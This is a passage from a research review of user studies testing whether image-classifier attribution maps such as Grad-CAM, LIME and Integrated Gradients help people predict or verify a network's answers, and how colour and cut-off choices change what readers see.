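Integrated Gradients is an exception in their own figures. Its marked parts were more alike on the leaves (0.411) than on the foxes (0.388), yet its maps significantly improved predictions on the leaves. The correlation also depends on only three pairs of classes, which differ in other ways. The husky network had one simple rule, which the researchers had planted. The fox network had learned from a huge collection of photographs, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that people could pick up from 15 examples. The group without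 maps made no lasting progress on the foxes, scoring 58.8% in both the first test and the last. A different type of explanation might also have failed with a model like that.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 465 participants, which tested other types of explanation and none of the four methods. Three of its five groups saw concept explanations, which try to show what the model responds to by identifying patterns that recur across many images, such as a fox's ears or a bird's beak. On huskies and wolves, the paper's new method, also called VisionLogic, reached a usefulness ratio of 1.25, while two older concept methods scored 1.01 and 0.89. On kit foxes and red foxes, all three scored below the group without explanations, with ratios of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.92.

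None of these methods helped with the foxes, which is some evidence that the lack of a "what" isn't the whole problem, but it doesn't refute the account. People without explanations already predicted about 86% of the fox labels in this version, compared with 60% in the original, so there was little room to improve. VisionLogic also presents its concepts as coloured regions on photographs, and people still can't tell from a region captioned "fox ears" which feature of the ears the model used.

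### Predicting when the network will be right

People using a network often want to know whether it can handle a certain kind of image. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether maps help people judge this for the network VGG16. The 64 participants had technical backgrounds. The maps came from LRP, which is not one of the four methods covered here. In pilot studies, most people had preferred LRP's contours to LIME's superpixels.

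Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, or in other rounds a horse, in a new photograph. They could see twelve similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw maps of these twelve, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct prediction over the 14 photographs in the test.

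The scores were low because people expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct result in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which the network was correct only 42.9% of the time. Across all groups, people predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Someone who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have scored 71%, more than the average participant with maps.

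A map may be least informative when the network misses an object. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that when the network had failed to detect an animal, its map usually marked very little. Readers can see from such a map that the network found no evidence of the animal, but not what evidence it would have needed.

Kares and colleagues set a similar task using Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. They report results from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with attribution maps. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, such as a breed of dog, with maps from a ResNet-50 network. They estimated what percentage of the class the network labelled correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs from the class the network would get right.

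| | Average error in the estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks and better than guided backpropagation on the first. The researchers had expected guided backpropagation to do best. Grad-CAM's advantage was small. Each participant made 72 predictions about single photographs, and those with LIME maps got about two more wrong than those with Grad-CAM maps.

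Part of this advantage could come from the display. The photograph was clearly visible under the Grad-CAM maps but faint under the LIME maps. Kares and colleagues put the original photograph above every map to reduce the difference, but readers of LIME maps still had to match the map to the photograph in their heads.

The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps were useful. An error rate of 37% is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but that is a weak comparison because ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. If the photographs in this experiment were typical, a participant who ignored the maps and always predicted that the model would be right would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

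Participants did not seem to notice how hard the task was. After two practice rounds, 96% agreed they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. Average satisfaction with the Grad-CAM maps was 3.98 out of 5. Satisfaction and trust did not differ between the maps, so no one could have told from the ratings that people with LIME maps were making more mistakes.

None of the experiments covers all four methods. LIME has the least evidence, because none of them compared people who predicted a model's answers using LIME maps with people who predicted without maps. Kares and colleagues cite a study by Khadivpour and colleagues in which people predicted about equally well with LIME and Grad-CAM, but it had only 20 participants, who made five predictions per method.

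### Predicting the effect of a change

Someone who understands a model should also be able to predict what it will do when part of the image changes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested a closely related skill with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written across them. The word always named the object in one set of training images and was random in another. The researchers removed the words from test photographs to find out which networks depended on them. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the word.

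Fifty crowd workers then studied Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps, four photographs at a time, and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the word were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, little better than guessing. For the cab network trained on words that always matched the pictures, they thought the word mattered more. They would therefore have expected the network to struggle without the words, but it did not.

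Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not. A developer who chose SmoothGrad could therefore have come away with the opposite impression from one who chose Integrated Gradients. The study had no group without maps, but the results were so close to guessing that people can't have learned much from the maps.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), 60 engineering students in three groups of 20 answered ten questions. Each question showed a photograph and two copies of it with different parts covered. The students chose the copy for which they thought a VGG network would give the original label a higher probability. They answered each question first without an explanation and then with one.

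Students given a Grad-CAM map got 5.3 of the ten questions right on average. Twenty people answering by coin toss would average at least that many about one time in five. Students given a map from I-GOS, a newer method that also produces a single heatmap, averaged 5.4. In both groups, students were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The researchers argue that a single heatmap hides the fact that several separate parts of a photograph may each be enough for the label. They divided every photograph in ImageNet's validation set into 49 squares and searched for small sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original probability when everything else was covered. For 80% of the photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. Many photographs had more than one such set with no squares in common. For example, a goldfinch's head alone might be enough, and so might its wing. A heatmap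 that marks both parts doesn't show whether the network needs both or only one of them. The earlier example of a photograph with two huskies has the same ambiguity.

An alternative, the structured attention graph, shows up to three sufficient sets of squares and how far the probability falls as squares are removed from each. Students with these graphs answered an average of 8.6 of the ten questions correctly and were less confident when they were wrong, but they took longer.

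The comparison favours the graphs, because they show the network's probabilities for partly covered images and the questions were about such images. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. A new group of students who couldn't click scored significantly lower, but still significantly higher than the Grad-CAM group. Grad-CAM's weak result doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Its map marks the parts that raise the class score, and people could not use it to predict which parts the network could do without.

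### When faithful maps do not lead to better predictions

The prediction experiments give little support to the assumption that people learn more from maps that do well on computer tests of faithfulness, such as the covering test described earlier. Developers of attribution methods tend to make this assumption, and they usually measure faithfulness with such tests.

Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its result on the covering test. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, with some of the methods that did best on the test among the least useful to people. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better. The researchers also used how well the maps compressed as JPEG files to estimate how complicated they looked, since a smooth blur takes up less space than speckle. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the huskies and wolves, but the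 results on the leaves were inconclusive.

Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of their seven measures, including the covering test, but people predicted best with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is also the method whose maps barely changed in the scrambling tests described earlier, so there was already reason to doubt that its good scores made it a good method.

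The researchers also checked whether people's estimates were more accurate for the classes whose maps scored well. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people did better when more of the map fell inside a box around the object. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better when the maps were less stable under slight changes to the photograph, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

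The p-values overstate the evidence for these links. The experiment had only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If two or three classes were easy to judge for some unrelated reason, the same coincidental link would appear in every participant's answers. With 21 combinations of measure and method, about one would also reach significance by chance.

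Maps from different methods differ in much more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and Integrated Gradients maps are speckled, so if people learn more from Grad-CAM, the reason could be either its smoothness or its faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only correctness. They used line graphs instead of photographs, so their results may not fully apply to images.

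Each graph was a random zigzag with either a peak or a valley added at a random place. A simulated AI labelled graphs with an added peak "A" and those with an added valley "B". The zigzag had peaks and valleys of its own, so people could hardly find the added one without help. A heatmap marked its place. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch but otherwise looked the same.

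The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, first made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, unlike in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. They could not reveal the answer, because their position was unrelated to the label.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
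|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The 70% and 55% groups did not differ meaningfully, since both were close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 15 points. If the same holds for images, a small improvement on a faithfulness measure may make no difference to readers, and even a large one may not help if both maps are poor.

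Of the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and the rest did much worse. The heatmaps marked the right part of the line, but people had to discover for themselves that a peak meant "A" and a valley meant "B". When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the line beneath it.

Predicting well also did not always mean knowing the rule. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Among people who named the right rule, 12 of 14 predicted well with the perfect heatmaps, but only eight of 17 did with the slightly shifted ones. The original husky and wolf test counted how many students mentioned snow, which may not show how well they could predict the model's answers.

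People's sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they could predict it. In the group with 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

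## Whether the maps help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

People who can't predict a model's answers may still be able to judge whether a given answer is right. In the usual test, a person sees a photograph, the model's answer (such as "husky") and an attribution map, and decides whether to accept the answer. A useful map would lead people to accept more right answers, fewer wrong ones, or both.

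### Better judgement and more agreement

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right. Without maps, a person accepts 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. With maps, the same person accepts 40 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The person agrees with the model more often with maps but makes 65 correct decisions either way, because the five extra wrong answers accepted cancel out the five extra right ones.

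If the model is usually right, the same change looks like an improvement. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right, and the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the previous example. Correct decisions rise from 68 to 74, although the maps have not made the person any better at spotting errors. Accepting every answer would give 80 correct decisions.

A fairer measure is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. In this example, the difference is 30 percentage points with or without maps.

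### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people recruited online. Half checked labels for ImageNet photographs and half checked dog breeds. The labels came from ResNet-34, a convolutional network.

Everyone saw the predicted label, a short definition, three sample photographs of that class and the network's confidence in its answer. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

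- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the one in question.

The researchers had also tried Integrated Gradients in a pilot study, but dropped it because they judged its maps too noisy to be useful.

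The table shows how often each group accepted the network's answers for ordinary, unaltered photographs.

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet, right answers | ImageNet, wrong answers | Dogs, right answers | Dogs, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
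| Prominent object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

With Grad-CAM maps, people accepted slightly more of both the right and wrong answers. On ImageNet, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was 49 points with Grad-CAM and 46 without a map. On dogs, it was 17 points with or without Grad-CAM. The similar photographs widened the gap to 53 points on ImageNet but narrowed it to 13 on dogs.

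Maps were no more helpful with the network's most confident errors. When the network gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence, people with Grad-CAM maps accepted it 60% of the time on ImageNet and 80% of the time on dogs, compared with 57% and 74% without maps.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the real mix of ImageNet photographs, where most of the network's answers are right. A rule that accepted every answer above a fixed confidence level was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with Grad-CAM maps reached 88.8%. Nearly all of the four-point gain from Grad-CAM came from easy photographs that the network had labelled correctly and confidently. People accepted 98% of those answers with the maps and 92% without them. They became no better at rejecting easy errors, so the benefit was fewer needless rejections,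 which does not help a developer who wants to catch mistakes.

On the real mix of dog photographs, the confidence rule was correct 81.1% of the time. Every group shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse, while people shown similar photographs did slightly better, at 82.9%. The similar photographs had made people worse at telling right breed predictions from wrong ones, but this group still scored higher because the photographs made them more willing to agree with a network that was usually right.

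### Altered images and similar photographs

A third of the test images were adversarial: the researchers had made tiny changes that caused the network to mislabel them, though people can often still see what such images show. Another third were ordinary photographs that the network had mislabelled. The network labelled only the remaining third correctly, so someone who accepted every answer would have been right about a third of the time. The next table gives the average share of correct decisions across all three kinds of image.

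| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones significantly better than Grad-CAM did. In one example, the network had labelled a picture of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The three most similar lorikeet photographs all showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. The Grad-CAM map simply marked the bird. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right.

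Similar photographs can mislead people when the classes look alike. If the network mistakes a Gordon setter for a mountain dog, the nearest mountain dogs may look almost the same as the setter to someone who doesn't know the breeds. On dogs, similar photographs and extremal perturbation led to significantly worse decisions than the confidence score alone. People scored about one point lower with Grad-CAM, which was not a significant difference. Its maps often covered a large part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that separates the breeds. The maps tested by Colin and colleagues also did not help people predict the labels of foxes.

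The map of the most prominent object did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets of images. That map contained no information about how ResNet-34 reached its answer, so there is little sign that the information Grad-CAM provides helped people.

### People who know the methods

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM made the correct decision 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar photographs.

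The paper calls this difference significant, but the groups are very small, and a t-test that allows for their different spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09. No experts worked without an explanation, so the result can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them. Still, the result makes it less likely that lay people got so little from the maps merely because they didn't understand how Grad-CAM works.

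### Maps that fall on the object

Developers often test a map by checking whether it falls inside a box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such measures with people's decisions. The first is whether the map's highest point is in the box, the second is how much the map and the box overlap (IoU), and the third is whether the map counts as correct, meaning that this overlap is above one half.

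The correlations with people's accuracy were only 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on both image sets. People often made the right decision even when the map largely missed the object.

This comparison used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The right decision was always to accept the label, so the small positive correlations mean that people were slightly more willing to accept it when the map highlighted the object. They don't show whether better-placed maps help people reject errors.

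### Trust without labels

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the labels to keep participants from relying on what they already knew about the objects. Participants had to judge the network's answer from the photograph and the explanation alone. The researchers ran 19 experiments, each with 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, using photographs of bird species or ImageNet objects.

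In the agreement task, people saw one explanation and said how confident they were that the network was right. Guessing would give the correct decision half the time. With Grad-CAM, they believed the following shares of the network's answers:

| Photographs | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |

The gap was only 5 points for birds and 16 for ImageNet. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

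People believed many wrong answers, but the experiment can't show that the maps were the cause. It had no group without explanations, because a photograph with neither a label nor a map would have given people nothing to judge. Participants might have tended to answer "correct" whatever they saw. In the dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people without maps also accepted more than half of the wrong labels.

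That experiment is better evidence on over-trust because it had a comparison group. Grad-CAM raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by only 1.4 points on ImageNet and 2.2 points on dogs, which could easily be due to chance. On dogs, extremal perturbation and showing people similar photographs each raised it by about nine points, so the evidence that they cause over-trust is stronger than it is for Grad-CAM.

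### Choosing between four maps

The second task in *HIVE*, the distinction task, makes it harder for people to simply agree with the network's prediction. People saw four maps of the same photograph, each explaining a different label. They chose the map they thought belonged to the correct label and the one they thought belonged to the network's own answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on each question.

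| Question, with Grad-CAM maps | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: which map is for the correct label? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: which map is for the network's answer? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: which map is for the correct label? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: which map is for the network's answer? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, people picked out the map for its prediction about half the time, but they picked out the map for the true species hardly more often than they would have by guessing. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but almost no idea whether the prediction was wrong.

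People found the correct map slightly less often when they were told the true labels of the ImageNet photographs. Their success rate fell from 51.2% to 49.2% when the network was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels may have led people to judge maps by plausibility, favouring those that closely fit the named object.

Participants still valued explanations. Across all the experiments, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving. After learning their scores, they gave lower ratings of their understanding of the explanations.

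### Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients side by side

Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compared three of the four methods in one experiment. They collected answers in 2022 from 139 people, most with a university background. The heatmaps explained predictions by two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Participants saw a photograph, its true label and a heatmap, but not the network's answer, and guessed whether the network had labelled the photograph correctly.

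Each participant judged four photographs per method, two with right predictions and two with wrong ones. For comparison, they also judged some photographs using the network's confidence scores instead of a heatmap.

| Shown | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 35.6% | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
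| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 53.2% |

People did better than the 50% expected from guessing with all the methods, but only barely with LIME and Integrated Gradients. The gap between right and wrong answers was about 21 points for Grad-CAM, 9 for LIME and 7 for Integrated Gradients. Of the three, Grad-CAM helped people most, though they also believed the most wrong answers with it. They misjudged about 40% of the photographs with Grad-CAM, close to the 37% that Kares and colleagues found when people predicted which photographs a network would get right.

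Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP helped people most to question the AI's decisions, but people with SHAP maps doubted nearly all of them, including two thirds of the right ones. Doubt this broad is no more useful for finding errors than over-trust.

The confidence scores were significantly better than every map and much easier to read. Nguyen and colleagues gave these scores to all their groups, which may be one reason the maps in their study added so little. However, a wrong prediction can have a high confidence score, and the score doesn't show why the network made that prediction.

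Because participants knew the true label but not the network's answer, they could only check whether the map marked the right object. If the label was "husky" and the map marked a sledge, they might guess that the network had answered "dogsled". But the map would probably mark the dog whether the network had answered "husky" or "malamute", so it would not help them tell the two apart. As in the recognition tests, a method can also score worse for faithfully showing that the network used a shortcut. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge both the unrealistic set-up and the problem with shortcuts.

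None of these experiments includes occlusion. *From AI to Eye* (Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues, 2024) used occlusion maps to train people to tell male from female knees in X-rays without the model's help, but it did not test whether the maps help people catch a model's mistakes.

### A more favourable result for birds

Grad-CAM did better in a more recent pilot study. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) adapted both *HIVE* tasks for 33 people, who needed no knowledge of AI or birds. The researchers compared Grad-CAM with three image classifiers that explain their answers by pointing to parts of the bird, including a new one of their own.

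In the agreement task, people with Grad-CAM maps believed 72% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones. The average of their success rates on right and wrong answers was 64.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 73%. For the other three methods, this average was between 50.8% and 54.7%. These results are in the appendix, and the main text reports only the distinction task, in which the new classifier came first.

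In that task, people found the map for the true species 43.4% of the time with the new classifier's explanations and 40.4% of the time with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81). With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 49% of the time when the model was right and 32% when it was wrong.

With Grad-CAM, people believed almost the same share of right answers as for birds in *HIVE*, but the share of wrong answers they believed was 24 points lower. Each participant judged only three Grad-CAM maps in this task, so the choice of photographs could have greatly affected the result. Differences between Grad-CAM and the other three methods could also come from the classifiers, since each of those methods explains its own. Even so, Grad-CAM's result was clearly better than guessing, and a larger follow-up is under way.

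### Eye doctors and Integrated Gradients

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested Integrated Gradients with ten ophthalmologists. The doctors graded 1,796 photographs of the retina on a five-level scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They worked without help, with a chart of the probability the network gave each grade, or with the chart and a heatmap.

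The table shows how well they identified moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of cases they caught, and specificity is the share of the other images they correctly cleared.

| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Network's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Network's grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by another 1.2 points and lowered specificity by 0.6. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. On the full five-level scale, grades with heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced accuracy for patients without the disease (p = 0.006). One possible reason is that even the map of a healthy retina has a brightest spot, which a doctor might take for a lesion.

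*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier summary of the study that covers nine doctors and gives somewhat different figures. For patients with the disease, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heatmaps. The network alone scored 57.5%. Since the doctors with heatmaps did better than the network, they must have corrected some of its errors, though they may have relied mainly on their own training to do so.

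In most cases, the heatmaps added nothing to the grades. They helped when a patient had some disease but the network was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when it showed signs of advanced disease that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. A small bright mark can help in such cases by showing doctors where to look.

Both kinds of help also made grading slower, although the doctors sped up with practice, most of all with heatmaps. *HIVE* and the ImageNet experiments did not include such long practice. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later system that shows Integrated Gradients heatmaps only when the network detects disease, partly because of the extra time.

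### LIME and images of the gut

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) used images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that films the gut. A convolutional network had learned to detect bleeding in the images. The 60 participants were lay people, mostly with degrees in science or technology.

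Each participant judged 16 images for bleeding, then judged the same images again with explanations. They never saw the network's answer. One group of 20 saw LIME maps, which outlined the important superpixels in yellow. The other two groups saw explanations from SHAP and Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), respectively.

The average number of correct decisions rose from 13.95 to 14.15 with LIME (p = 0.74) and from 14.30 to 14.90 with CIU, but fell from 14.05 to 13.40 with SHAP. None of these changes was significant. People already did so well without help that there was little room to improve, and any gain could have come from seeing the images a second time. The paper still describes people as better at making decisions with explanations, which these results don't support.

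The network was right on about 98.6% of its validation images, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether people can catch its errors. In a more relevant test, participants judged whether each of 12 explanations was correct, five of which were wrong. On average, they got 8.85 right with LIME and 10.25 with CIU, compared with the six expected from guessing. But being able to spot a misplaced outline doesn't mean people can spot a wrong diagnosis, because the outline can be in the right place even when the diagnosis is wrong.

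LIME's average satisfaction rating was only 2 out of 5, and the participants who liked it least tended to make the most correct decisions.

### From clinicians to other readers

The retinal study is the most encouraging evidence for Integrated Gradients, but the benefits it found probably don't extend to non-experts. An ophthalmologist who sees a mark on a blood vessel can look closer and decide whether there is a lesion, while a lay reader can see that the network responded to something there but can't check whether it was right. The same map could therefore help the doctor correct the network's error but make the lay reader more willing to accept it.

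The results with Integrated Gradients are much weaker for lay people. In the experiment by Labarta and colleagues, lay participants did little better than guessing with these maps. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Chu and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces, a task that needs no special training.

Recognising the name of a class is not enough to make a map useful. Before each ImageNet question, Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether they knew the class. Those shown Grad-CAM maps decided correctly 72.7% of the time for classes they knew and 72.2% for classes they didn't. Someone who knows what a malamute is may still be unable to tell it from a husky, whereas an eye doctor has years of practice in telling healthy tissue from diseased tissue.

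## How colours, cut-offs and region shapes change what readers see

Attribution methods produce numbers, and the same numbers can give very different pictures depending on how a program draws them. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that naive ways of drawing attributions may not reflect them faithfully and can mislead.

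### From scores to colours

Someone drawing a map can give negative scores their own colour, hide them, or show only their size, so that −0.6 looks the same as 0.6. Grad-CAM removes negative scores in its last step, while the other three methods leave the choice open. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue, so the result also depends on whether the program drops the minus signs before or after adding them. Scores of 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue add up to 0, and the pixel stays dark. If the program drops the minus signs first, the total is 0.6 and the pixel is bright.

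A picture can also show whether scores are positive or negative without showing how large they are. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply to the scrambling tests, includes such pictures for handwritten digits. As the researchers scrambled the network, the total of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero. Readers could see the marked pen strokes break up, but not that the total had shrunk.

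To scale a map, many programs divide every score by the largest one, so a single extreme pixel can darken the rest. If one pixel scores 1 and the next 500 score about 0.05, those 500 get about 5% of full brightness and are almost invisible. Clipping scores at 0.05 brings them up to full brightness and may reveal the outline of a dog, but it also hides that one pixel scored about 20 times as much as the others.

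The colour scale then assigns a colour to each scaled score. On a blue-white-red scale, readers will probably take white to mean zero. But if the scores run from −0.2 to 0.6 and the program puts white at the midpoint, white means 0.2. A patch of fur that scores 0.1 then looks pale blue, as if it counted against "husky".

Most programs lay the colours over the photograph, which changes the colours again. Suppose a half-transparent map has a brightness of 0.6 over both snow, with a brightness of 0.9, and dark fur, with a brightness of 0.1. The blended image has a brightness of 0.75 on the snow and 0.35 on the fur, although the scores are equal. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) describes an alternative that shows more of the photograph where the scores are high. If low-scoring areas fade to black, a husky's black nose still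 looks black even when it has the highest score in the picture.

Readers can mistake an overlay for part of the object. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people without clinical training about photographs of skin lesions. One found that the uneven grey of a masked photograph made the lesion seem to vary in colour. Uneven colour is a warning sign of melanoma, so this display could lead a reader towards the wrong diagnosis.

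The last choice is how much of the map to show. Showing a fixed share, such as the top 5% of pixels, always marks the same amount of the image. Showing every pixel that scores above half of the maximum lets the marked area vary in size, but that size depends on the highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel's score doubles and nothing else changes, the rest of the map may vanish.

### One grid, two conclusions

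Suppose a method divides a photograph of a husky with a ball into nine cells and gives them these invented scores for "husky":

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sky, 0 | Ears, 0.3 | Sky, 0 |
| Middle | Snow, 0.1 | Muzzle, 0.4 | Snow, 0.1 |
| Bottom | Snow, 0.1 | Ball, −0.6 | Snow, 0.1 |

One program shows positive scores in red and negative scores in blue, with full colour at 0.6 and −0.6. Another ignores the signs, gives full brightness to every score of size 0.3 or more, and hides anything below half brightness.

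| Part | Score | Red and blue display | Brightness display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.4 | Red, 67% strength | Full brightness |
| Ears | 0.3 | Red, 50% strength | Full brightness |
| Each patch of snow | 0.1 | Red, 17% strength | Hidden |
| Sky | 0 | White | Hidden |
| Ball | −0.6 | Blue, full strength | Full brightness |

A reader of the red and blue picture would conclude that the dog's face supports "husky" and the ball counts strongly against it. A reader of the brightness picture would conclude that the ball supports "husky" as much as the face does, and might search the training photographs for huskies with balls. The first reader would expect the husky score to rise if the ball were removed, while the second would expect it to fall.

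Changing a single setting can matter as much. If the brightness display clipped scores at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the snow would also reach full brightness. Seven of the nine cells would then look equally important, and the map would seem diffuse.

### Colour scales and readers with visual impairments

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested the effect of colour with 455 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The experiment accompanied CUE, a model of how people understand explanations. In this model, a reader first perceives the picture, then makes sense of it, and finally draws conclusions about the classifier. Changing the colours should mainly affect perception.

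Each participant saw 16 photographs with maps explaining a convolutional network's predictions. Each participant's maps came from one method (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME) and appeared in three colour scales. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer blue-to-red scale, and Cividis runs from dark blue to yellow, with colours chosen to suit people with colour vision deficiency. For each map, participants judged whether the network's prediction was correct, said how confident they were, and rated their effort and efficiency.

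On average, participants got 51.4% of these judgements right, or about 8.2 out of 16, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. Their average confidence was 73%. They called the network right for 69.6% of its correct predictions and 66.8% of its wrong ones (assuming that the paper counts "the network is right" as the positive answer), so their answers barely depended on whether it was right. Scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, no more than guessing on 16 questions would produce, so they give no sign of a skilled minority. Only 13% of participants reported no experience with explainable AI.

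The paper does not report these results separately for each method, so they can't show whether Grad-CAM was easier to use than LIME. In the 2024 experiment by Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, people made about 60% of decisions correctly with Grad-CAM. If the three groups in the newer study were similar in size, people using Grad-CAM could have reached 60% only if those using the other two methods averaged about 47%, which is worse than guessing.

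Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, 55 of them colour blindness. They judged the predictions about as accurately as the others but reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency. The table shows the size of each gap, where 0 means that the groups gave similar ratings and 1 means that every participant without an impairment gave a better rating than every participant with one.

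| Colour scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
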